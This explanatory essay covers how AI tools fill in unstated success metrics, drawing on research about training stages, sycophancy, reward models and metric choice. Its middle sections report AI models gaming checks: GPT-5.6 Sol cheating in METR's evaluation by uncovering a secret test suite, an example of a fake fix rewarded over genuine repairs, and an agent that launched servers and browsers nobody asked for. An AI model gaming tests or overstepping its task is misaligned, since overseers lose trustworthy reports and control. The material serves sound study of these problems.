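# Underspecified objectives in AI-assisted work: how AI tools fill in an unstated metric, and how to detect and prevent it

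## What an unstated objective is and what fills the gap

People who give work to AI tools usually describe the task, but less often say how they will judge the result. Someone who asks for a sales forecast leaves open whether it is worse to guess too high or too low. Someone who asks for a faster program leaves open how much memory it may use. The tool still needs something to aim for, so it tends to use a measure that is standard for that kind of task, often without mentioning that other measures were possible. If the standard measure does not match what the person wanted, they get competent work on a slightly different problem and may not find out.

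Here is an invented example. A firm asks a tool for "a model that predicts which customers will leave". The firm has 1,000 customers, and 50 of them will leave. Contacting a customer costs $10. Contacting one who was about to leave saves the firm $100 on average, since some of those customers then stay. The tool could return any of these three models:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
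| Customers the model flags | 0 | 120 | 300 |
| Leavers among them | 0 | 40 | 48 |
| Stayers it rightly leaves alone | 950 | 870 | 698 |
| Accuracy | (0 + 950) / 1,000 = 95% | (40 + 870) / 1,000 = 91% | (48 + 698) / 1,000 = 74.6% |
| Recall | 0 / 50 = 0% | 40 / 50 = 80% | 48 / 50 = 96% |
| Value | $0 | 40 × $100 − 120 × $10 = $2,800 | 48 × $100 − 300 × $10 = $1,800 |

The firm did not name accuracy, recall or value as its metric, and a different model scores best on each. Accuracy is the share of all customers whom the model classifies correctly. Model A scores highest on it but is useless, because most customers stay and a model that flags nobody is right 95% of the time. Recall is the share of departing customers the model catches, and Model C scores highest on it. Value is the money saved minus the money spent on contacts, and Model B scores highest on it.

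The firm's request did not include the dollar figures that make value look like the obvious choice, and the tool could not have worked them out from customer records. The best model also depends on the exact figures. Moving from B to C adds 180 contacts, which cost $1,800, and reaches eight more leavers, which saves $800. If reaching a leaver saved $300 instead of $100, those eight would save $2,400 and C would be the better model.

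### Terms

The intended objective is what the person giving the work wants to achieve, whether or not they said it. For the firm, that is presumably to end up with as much money as possible. An underspecified objective is an instruction that leaves open two or more reasonable measures of success that would lead to different work. Many short requests omit the measure but aren't underspecified, because every reasonable measure would lead to the same result.

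The default objective is the measure of success a tool works towards when the instruction names none. Silent substitution happens when that default differs from the intended objective and the tool does not tell the user that it made a choice. If the tool had returned Model A with a note saying that it had maximised accuracy and that the firm might prefer another metric, the choice would still have been poor, but it would not have been silent. The firm could have corrected it in a minute.

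A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want, as accuracy would be here. How far a proxy diverts the work from what people want depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for the option that scores best on the proxy. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. A constraint is a limit the work must stay within whatever else it achieves, such as "do not delete files" or, for the firm, "do not contact anyone who has opted out".

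The tools are mostly language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of text from very large amounts of writing. Developers then train them further to follow instructions. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for instance by running code or editing files. The harness is the software around the model that gives an agent its tools, its standing instructions and any means of asking the user questions. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, credit developments in harnesses with turning models that only predict text into agents that act, often without checking with the user before they finish. They cite the AI researcher Simon Willison, who gave an agent the small job of finding out why a web app was showing an unwanted scroll bar. By the time he checked on it, the agent had launched browsers, written its own screenshot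 tool and started a local web server, none of which he had requested.

A clarifying question is one the tool asks the user, before it commits, to settle something the instruction left open. If an agent's harness gives it no way to ask, the agent has to guess, stop, or write down its assumption and continue.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as "the omission of essential requirements in a prompt", which leaves "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors" possible. A prompt is the written instructions a person gives to a language model. The paper's running example is a travel adviser. The developer's prompt sets a friendly tone and forbids handling bookings, but does not mention visas. Two versions of the adviser can both obey the prompt while only one of them reminds a traveller to get a visa. The definition covers requirements of every sort,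 including a measure of success. Yang and colleagues found that models often fill in a missing requirement without being asked, but not reliably.

Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, deal with predictive modelling only, and their definition is correspondingly exact. An agent receives an observation o = (p, d), where p is the prompt and d is the data. Before it can build anything it has to commit to a framing, which they write as a pair:

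θ = (T, M)

T is the prediction target, the quantity the model predicts. M is the evaluation objective, which consists of the metric that scores the predictions and the form of output that metric requires. Let C(o) be the set of framings that the prompt and data reasonably allow. The task is fully specified if C(o) has one member and ambiguous if it has more. When a task is ambiguous and an agent commits to a framing other than the intended one without asking, Stoisser and colleagues call the result an "unflagged misframing". It is a form of silent substitution that an experiment can count. They expect the agent to notice that the prompt and data do not settle the framing and to ask, rather than to guess the intended one.

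In one of their tasks, a small change to the prompt leaves the metric unstated. The agent has to recognise cactuses in aerial photographs, and the original prompt names ROC-AUC as the metric, which rewards a model for ranking likely cases above unlikely ones. The altered prompt mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". The photographs and the submission format stay the same, but the agent no longer knows whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels.

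The firm's request specifies neither T nor M. The table shows what depends on the choice of M. For T, "leave" could mean closing an account or buying nothing for six months, and the firm might benefit more from predicting which customers would stay if someone called them.

### Why requests leave things out

Ordinary speech relies on leaving things out, so an unstated objective isn't always a sign of careless writing. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity with unspoken rules, or maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes his maxim of Quantity as giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more. In one of Grice's examples, a motorist says he is low on gas, and the other person replies that there is a station around the corner. The motorist assumes that the station is open and has gas to sell. The other person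 doesn't need to say so, and it would sound odd if they did.

Some objectives go unstated because the person does not yet know them. A manager who has never worked out what a retained customer is worth cannot include the figure in a request without making it up. The maxims can conflict in such cases, because speakers are also supposed to avoid claims for which they lack evidence.

How omissions are filled in depends on who is listening. Winograd (1973), in *Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, pointed out that speakers rely on an intelligent hearer to fill in whatever their words omit, and that this is a serious problem for anyone building a computer model of language. Schneier and Raghavan quote a dialogue from his later book with Fernando Flores, in which one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and the other says yes. When the first person can't find it and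 asks where it is, the other replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

John McCarthy (1986), one of the founders of AI research, rejected the book's general attack on his approach but said he especially liked the refrigerator question. He granted that some of the book's examples were a problem for the formal methods AI had used until then, and thought handling them properly would take much more elaborate ones.

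A current language model is unlikely to answer a question about water in the refrigerator by mentioning the water inside an eggplant, because it is general knowledge that nearly everybody who asks wants a drink. The customer request is harder. General knowledge rules out the silly readings but not accuracy, recall or value, since a competent analyst might choose any of them for some firm. Schneier and Raghavan observe that a competent person generally either knows enough context to get a request right or knows to ask. General knowledge doesn't include this firm's margins, so asking is the only dependable way to get them.

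People who write prompts professionally also habitually leave requirements unstated. Yang and colleagues describe developers who start with a minimal prompt, expect the model to fill the gaps with common sense, and add an instruction whenever an output disappoints them. Prompt writing mostly lacks requirements engineering, the stage of a conventional software project in which the team systematically works out what the program must do.

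Trial and error catches the problems that appear in the few outputs a developer reads. It tends to miss requirements that apply only sometimes, such as the visa reminder, which matters only for trips abroad. It also misses rare but serious failures and requirements that are hard to check by eye, such as whether the sights in an itinerary are close together. A missing measure of success is similarly hard to notice, since Model A's 95% looks fine until somebody counts the leavers it caught.

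### Four problems that look similar

In reward hacking, an AI system exploits a weakness in a metric that the user chose. If the firm had asked for the highest accuracy on a test file, for example, the agent could have copied the answers out of the file and scored 100% without predicting anything. This differs from silently substituting an objective, where the tool may do honest work on a metric that the user never chose.

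Stating the wrong metric is a different problem from leaving it unstated, because the mistake is the user's. If the firm asks for the highest possible recall, a model that flags all 1,000 customers achieves 100% but loses the firm $5,000. King Midas, whom Schneier and Raghavan cite as a precedent, made the same mistake when he wished for gold. A more helpful tool might have questioned the request, but the user chose the metric.

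Sometimes a tool fails because it lacks the skill. If it tried to maximise value but produced a weak model because it prepared the data badly, clearer instructions about the objective would not have helped. Schneier and Raghavan make a similar distinction: when a user asks for third-quarter numbers and gets the second quarter's, they count that as plain failure rather than a misreading of the request. A user can tell which problem they have by supplying the missing information and seeing whether the work improves. When Stoisser and colleagues let agents ask one question, the agents recovered much of the lost performance, which suggests that missing information caused a substantial part of the trouble.

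"Underspecification" also has an older meaning in machine learning, which Stoisser and colleagues distinguish from their own. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the term to a training procedure that can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data (examples that developers keep out of training and use for testing). They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit equally well.

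In their notation, the procedure looks for a predictor f with a low expected loss on data from the training distribution P:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is the input, Y is the correct label, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. F* is the set of predictors whose loss is close to the lowest achievable. When F* has many members, the procedure returns an arbitrary one, and the members may behave very differently on data that does not resemble P.

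D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. Performance on held-out data stayed about the same, but performance on stress tests varied. These tests check behaviour that matters in use, such as whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients.

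The variation between copies distinguishes this problem from a simple mismatch between training data and real use. One example of such a mismatch is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they believe to be cancerous. The marks did predict the diagnosis in the training pictures, so any copy that scored as well as possible there would have had the same flaw.

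The firm would face this older problem if it asked for value and training produced two models that were each worth $2,800 on last year's customers, but one relied heavily on calls to a helpline that the firm was about to close. Naming a metric would not help the firm choose between them, because it would already have named one and the two models tie on it. In the original example, the firm has not named a metric, and A, B and C do not tie on any, so naming one would settle the choice.

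### Cost in place of need

In the best-documented real case, software developers filled the gap themselves, without an AI tool. Hospitals and insurers in the United States run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so software helps to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, outputs and training objective of one widely used tool. The tool automatically nominated patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

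The tool's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. Insurance records include costs but no direct measure of need, so the developers trained the tool to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

Predicting cost seemed reasonable because sicker patients cost more on average and the programmes exist partly to save money. It was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, for reasons that include transport, working hours, distrust and doctors' perceptions. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. For the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, so the tool gave them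 lower scores than their health warranted. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Closing that gap in a simulation raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Checking the tool against its own target would have revealed almost nothing wrong. At the median risk score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients had costs of $4,995. In terms of the pair (T, M), the tool did well on its metric but had the wrong prediction target.

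The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The results below are for the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Prediction target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
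| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of these targets is defensible, and the models perform similarly overall. But one measure of the make-up of the group that gets help nearly doubles depending on which target is chosen, and many users of the tool would never have seen that choice.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of this. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Within each band of risk scores, selecting patients at random would have made that share 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

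When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its White patients. Together they kept the tool's data and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the study's funder, the researchers later offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health care algorithms. To catch such targets earlier, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for comparing the same three candidate targets, and reports that 1,024 patient records were enough to identify the least biased one.

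Data scientists call this step problem formulation: turning a practical goal into a question that data can answer. Language models now do some of it. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 of them to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, health care and employment. The intended target was the outcome a person would have without any intervention. Past records can mislead here, since patients who received intensive care may have done better because of it and so look low-risk. (This is a different flaw from using cost as a proxy, which Zhang and Coston did not test.)

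With no hint in the prompt, none of the six models tested in August 2026 allowed for the problem in the child-welfare and health care tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of health care responses and 78% of employment responses. In 86 of the newer models' 150 child-welfare responses, the written explanation mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not correct for it. Only a user who read those explanations closely would have had any warning.

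## How training supplies the default objective

The prompts in Zhang and Coston's study contained no hint about which outcome to predict, but every program the models wrote had to predict one. A model's choice in such a case comes from its training and from any standing instructions that accompany the request. Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage leaves tendencies that show most clearly when instructions leave something unspecified.

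In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which favours whatever most often follows a request like the user's. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of instructions paired with good answers. In preference training, they push it towards answers that raters chose over others, so it picks up whatever raters tend to reward, including length, agreement and tidy formatting. Many current models also go through reinforcement learning on automatic checks, which favours passing the check because the model earns a reward when, for example, its code passes a set of tests. Finally, whoever builds the harness adds standing instructions that introduce further aims.

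### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a tool receives a prompt x that names no metric. The simplest description of what it does is that it holds a probability p(M | x) for each possible metric M and works towards the likeliest one:

M̂ = argmax_M p(M | x)

For the firm that wants to know which customers will leave, suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for recall and 0.2 for value (invented numbers). Accuracy is the most likely metric, so the tool returns Model A, which flags no customers.

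A more careful tool would weigh all the metrics. Let u(a, M) be how good a piece of work a is if M turns out to be what the user wanted. The tool then picks the work with the highest weighted total:

a* = argmax_a Σ_M p(M | x) · u(a, M)

The tool needs a common scale to add percentages and dollars. The table below shows each model's score divided by the best score among the three on that metric.

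| Metric | Probability | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Recall | 0.3 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Value | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Weighted total | | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Model B is the best choice, even though the metric it does best on is the least likely of the three to be the one the firm meant. It does fairly well on all three metrics, while Model A is worthless unless the firm meant accuracy. If the relative odds of recall and value stay the same, the tool would have to assign accuracy a probability above 95% before A became the better choice. The choice of scale is also an assumption, but B still wins if the worst model on each metric scores zero.

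When a tool acts on the most likely metric, its output also doesn't show how uncertain that choice was. The tool returns Model A whether the probability that accuracy is the intended metric is 0.5 or 0.99, but asking the firm would be of much use only in the first case.

The formula describes how a language model behaves, and the model need not contain an explicit list of metrics. It writes a program piece by piece, and once it writes the line that names a metric, the rest of the program follows from that line. Most tools choose each piece of text partly at random, so in this example about half of all runs would use accuracy and three in ten would use recall. Each run would still commit to one metric. If repeated runs agreed, that would show only that one metric dominates p(M | x), and that metric could still be wrong for this firm.

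Weighing the metrics would not help if the probabilities were very inaccurate. Training bases them on what usually follows such prompts or what earns a reward, not on what the firm wants.

### Predicting text

During pretraining, a model receives a penalty of −log p for each piece of text, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Over many examples, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 70% of tutorials on predicting customer departures report accuracy, the model does best by giving accuracy a probability of 70%. The model therefore learns what people usually do, including habits that careful analysts would call mistakes. Models can also perform better on familiar material. This may partly explain why the models in Zhang and Coston's study did better on the employment task, which used a well-known dataset.

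In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested how much of a model's behaviour comes from this stage. They studied cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing an irrelevant high number. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction data and separately on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases in each resulting model by comparing its answers to prompts with and without the biasing element.

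The models' biases grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data, so pretraining mattered more. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are better separated, was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. Even 0.104 is a low score, and the groups overlapped a good deal. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

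Fine-tuning still had a role. In one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, both models scored close to zero before fine-tuning. Afterwards OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most OLMo versions stayed negative and most T5 versions stayed positive. Pretraining seems to have set the direction of the bias, and fine-tuning brought it out. The models are small and older, and their architectures differ, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the pretraining text from that of the architecture. It also did not test which metric a model chooses.

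Models can also copy what people do without understanding why they do it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth the same. They also told the models that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and gave three similar examples. Those choices don't show which currency people like, because anyone would take the larger sum. Both models still favoured the currency that people had chosen, and GPT-4o inferred in every written answer that people preferred it. In another experiment, the models copied the reported behaviour of 43 people about as readily as that of 10,583.

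Scientific descriptions of a bias had a similar effect. GPT-4o normally gave losses 1.09 times the weight of gains. This rose to 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract of a paper reporting strong loss aversion in humans, and was still 1.52 with the full paper, which called the tendency disproportionate. But Yechiam and Tarabeih had told the model to answer using only the information provided, so it may just have been following instructions. All of these experiments put the human behaviour in the prompt, so they are at best indirect evidence of what models absorb from training text.

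### A key that opens nothing

A test in a simple maze comes closer to showing a learned association affecting behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as the agent. It could see the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square, moving one step at a time.

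In one version a locked door blocked the way, and the agent had to collect a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. It made few wasteful moves, and 75% of them took it towards the key.

In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference for keys would presumably take each route about half the time. The tested agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% in matching grids without it, but a difference of that size on about 100 pairs of runs could easily be chance. Reflecting or rotating ordinary grids made no significant difference to performance, so a general preference for certain directions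 probably doesn't explain how often the agent picked up the key.

The third version is the most relevant to unstated objectives. The instruction specified the goal square, but nothing in the task favored one short route over the other, and the agent seems to have chosen based on the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the agent had learned from its training text that keys go with progress in games, but they did not test this by changing the training. The prompt may also explain the choice, because it included the meaning of the key symbol. Another of Grice's maxims, Relation, is that speakers should be relevant, so mentioning the key could itself have worked as a hint that it mattered to the task.

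### Training on ratings

In preference training, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer a rater chose. Many then train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. They fit the scores so that differences between them predict the raters' choices. For a question Q and answers R₁ and R₂, the usual formula is:

P(R₁ chosen over R₂) = σ(W(Q, R₁) − W(Q, R₂))

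W is the score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference between scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Because a choice alone doesn't show why the rater made it, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for any feature that tends to accompany the chosen answer.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such features in 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train many of the best open reward models. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, the human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The structured answers may also have been better in other ways, so the 65.5% figure does not isolate the effect of formatting.

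Training can turn a modest preference like this into a nearly fixed habit. In the formula above, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.64. Developers usually train the language model to maximise its score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The optimal model under that rule multiplies its earlier odds of writing a list by e^(0.64/β). Suppose it used to write lists half the time, and that list and prose are otherwise equally good. With β = 1, it would write lists 65.5% of the time, just as often as raters chose them. With β = 0.1, the odds would be about 600 to 1, and it would write a list 99.8% of the time. This happens even if the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly, so it does not depend on reward-model overoptimisation.

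Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features of answers: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest much the same. For each feature, they showed 100 pairs to reward models, language-model judges and people, with four reward models, three judges and three people assessing each pair. The reward models and language-model judges chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

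Reward models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of the pairs that tested structure, so a default of tidy lists reflects what many people like in answers to short questions. Most raters favour that default, but it would still fail a user who wants a connected argument in prose. On vagueness and jargon, the models' choices differed from people's more than half the time, and those defaults suit hardly anyone.

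Bharadwaj and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 that found longer answers tend to get better ratings. They then tried to change this preference by fine-tuning reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. This is causal evidence that preference data can shift these tendencies, although it does not prove that the original data produced all of them.

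Language models can also supply the ratings. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes a set of 378,341 preference pairs assembled by the developers of OLMo 2, a model with public training data. Twenty language models wrote the answers and GPT-4o graded them. GPT-4o was also one of the three judges in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, and those judges chose the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. A model trained on such grades could therefore become more agreeable than one trained on human ratings, unless the grading rubric corrected for this.

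*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that sycophancy appears in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, during direct preference optimisation. This method skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad examples produced as much sycophancy or more, so a flaw in one method's formula is unlikely to be the cause. The paper instead describes sycophantic agreement as passing from a teacher model to the model in training.

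### Recovering what training rewarded

Few developers could list everything a reward model rewards. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to work out the list from how a model's answers change during training. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs the reward scores and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. It approximates the reward r for prompt x and answer y as a combination of a few simpler scores:

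r(x, y) ≈ C(r₁(x, y), …, r_k(x, y))

Each r_i is an objective written in plain words, such as "increase response length", and a language model scores answers against it. C sets how much each objective counts.

The method builds the list one objective at a time:

1. It finds prompts where the objectives so far explain the reward worst.
2. It shows another language model how the answers to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and asks for a description of the trend.
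3. It picks the description that most improves the fit.
4. It keeps that description only if several language models can apply it consistently and the scores follow a smooth trend over training.

To check a finished list, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on the listed objectives alone and measured how much of the original reward it earned. It consistently earned over 90% of what the original trained model did. Because two models can earn similar rewards in different ways, the researchers also asked people which of four responses most resembled the original model's. Participants picked the one from Obj-Disco 35.6% of the time, which is better than the closest rival's 27.1% but not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

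One of the reward models tested with Obj-Disco was an open model meant to promote helpfulness. In a typical run, Obj-Disco gave the largest weight, 0.35, to specific and clear practical advice. It gave 0.27 to longer answers and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. A developer who chose this reward model because it was labeled as promoting helpfulness would also have been training for length. In 58.8% of 34 runs, Obj-Disco found at least one objective that a language-model judge flagged as misaligned. Checking a hand-written list of 15 objectives found one in 44.1% of runs, and asking a language model to guess the objectives from a random sample of outputs never found one.

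The method seems to work better with the intermediate checkpoints. It found the misaligned behaviour in three out of four trials with the full series, but in only one out of four with just the first and last versions of the model, though four trials are too few to say much. Users of commercial tools generally have neither the checkpoints nor the reward scores, so this is a method for developers. Even developers can miss a misaligned objective with it, since it failed to flag one in about two-fifths of the runs.

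### Training on automatic checks

For programming and mathematics, developers can often replace the rater with a check that a computer runs. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model make several attempts at the same task. It compares each attempt's reward r_i with the others in the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes attempts with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely.

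Suppose a model makes four attempts to repair a program. Three are genuine repairs that each fail one difficult test. The fourth repairs nothing and just returns the answers needed to pass the tests. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives each genuine attempt −0.58 and the fake +1.73, so training pushes the model towards the fake. If one of the genuine attempts had also passed, it and the fake would both have got +1, because the reward depends only on whether the tests pass.

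A model trained over many rounds to pass tests may treat passing them as the aim of any programming task. But a user who asks for a bug fix in a project that includes tests has not said that passing them is the measure of success. The user may see the tests as a rough guide that leaves many cases uncovered.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found test-passing on a large scale in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

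METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. It counts as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy the task disallows. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on what METR did with such runs:

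| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in both. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. A buyer who asked only for "the time horizon" would leave unspecified a choice that matters more than most differences between models.

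Some of these strategies broke explicit rules, so they are not cases of a tool filling a gap in its instructions. But they suggest that the aim of passing can be strong enough to override instructions, in which case it would probably also operate where instructions are missing. METR did not establish that reinforcement learning caused the cheating, and it notes that task wording and the prompts in the test harness can also affect how often cheating occurs.

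### Goblins and standing instructions

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward meant for one setting altered a model's behaviour in others. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors even more often.

The main clue was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Its standing instructions called for playful language, which explained some of the difference. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

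That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions rose under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the style had transferred, and suggests that later training could spread it further because developers fine-tune models on some of the models' own outputs. If those outputs contain a verbal tic, the next round of training makes it more common. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

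OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with that personality. This supports the idea of transfer. But OpenAI does not report retraining a model with only the reward removed, so how much each factor contributed remains unknown.

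A stray metaphor does little damage to a user's work, but the same process could spread a measure of success from one feature to others. If developers rewarded brevity in a summarising feature, for example, the model might begin to leave out caveats elsewhere. A user who had never switched on that feature would have no reason to connect it with the missing caveats.

OpenAI dealt with the problem in Codex, its coding agent, by adding a standing instruction. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the prompt contained two instructions not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request. Codex users would have worked under this rule without having written it. The rule is harmless, but a harness can also include instructions to keep answers short or to finish without asking questions, and these affect p(M | x) just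 as the user's own words do. Standing instructions are easier to inspect than training. In this case OpenAI had published them, along with a command for removing the lines about goblins.

### Tracing a default to its source

The most convincing way to show that certain training data caused a behaviour is to remove the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. This is expensive and requires access to the data, so researchers have mostly done it with small open models.

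Xiao and Aranguri used a less compute-intensive search to decide which data were worth testing. They took the OLMo 2 model from just before preference training and recorded its internal activity as it processed two answers to the same prompt, one generated before that training and one after. The difference between the recordings represents the change in behaviour. They calculated the same difference for the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair. When the two differences point in a similar direction, the pair probably pushed the model towards the new behaviour.

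The search linked groups of preference pairs to two harmless defaults that the model showed after preference training: putting section titles in bold and giving wordier replies to short greetings such as "Hi". Xiao and Aranguri confirmed that both changes were real, but they retrained the model only to investigate a third, a safety failure. Removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest for that failure, about 8% of the total, reduced it by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. The search is the only evidence linking the bold titles and wordier replies to particular data.

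Sycophancy has been harder to trace to particular training examples. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that using a similar search to filter out up to 60,000 examples had only weak effects on sycophancy, although the technique worked on other behaviours. One plausible reason is that a great many pairs each contribute a little to the tendency, and each looks unremarkable.

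Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour even harder to trace to its source in training, because the model generates its own training examples as it goes. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour so that its source would be known. He taught a small Qwen model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first through a few examples and then by rewarding attempts that gave this response. He then tested whether standard attribution methods, which trace a behaviour to the training steps that most resemble it mathematically, could find the rewarded attempts.

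The methods did four to five times better than chance. But ranking the steps only by how much they changed the model, without any reference to "QZXBT", did about as well, and it matched or beat the best method in two of the three runs. The methods were mostly finding the steps where the model learned a lot. When Nautiyal looked for the individual attempts responsible, the results varied from one run to the next. The rewarded attempts did contribute to the behaviour. In a closely matched earlier experiment, he retrained the model without them, and the behaviour became 15 to 35 percentage points less common. Removing the same number of random attempts changed nothing. The study has a single author and covers one model of 1.5 billion parameters, so larger systems may behave differently.

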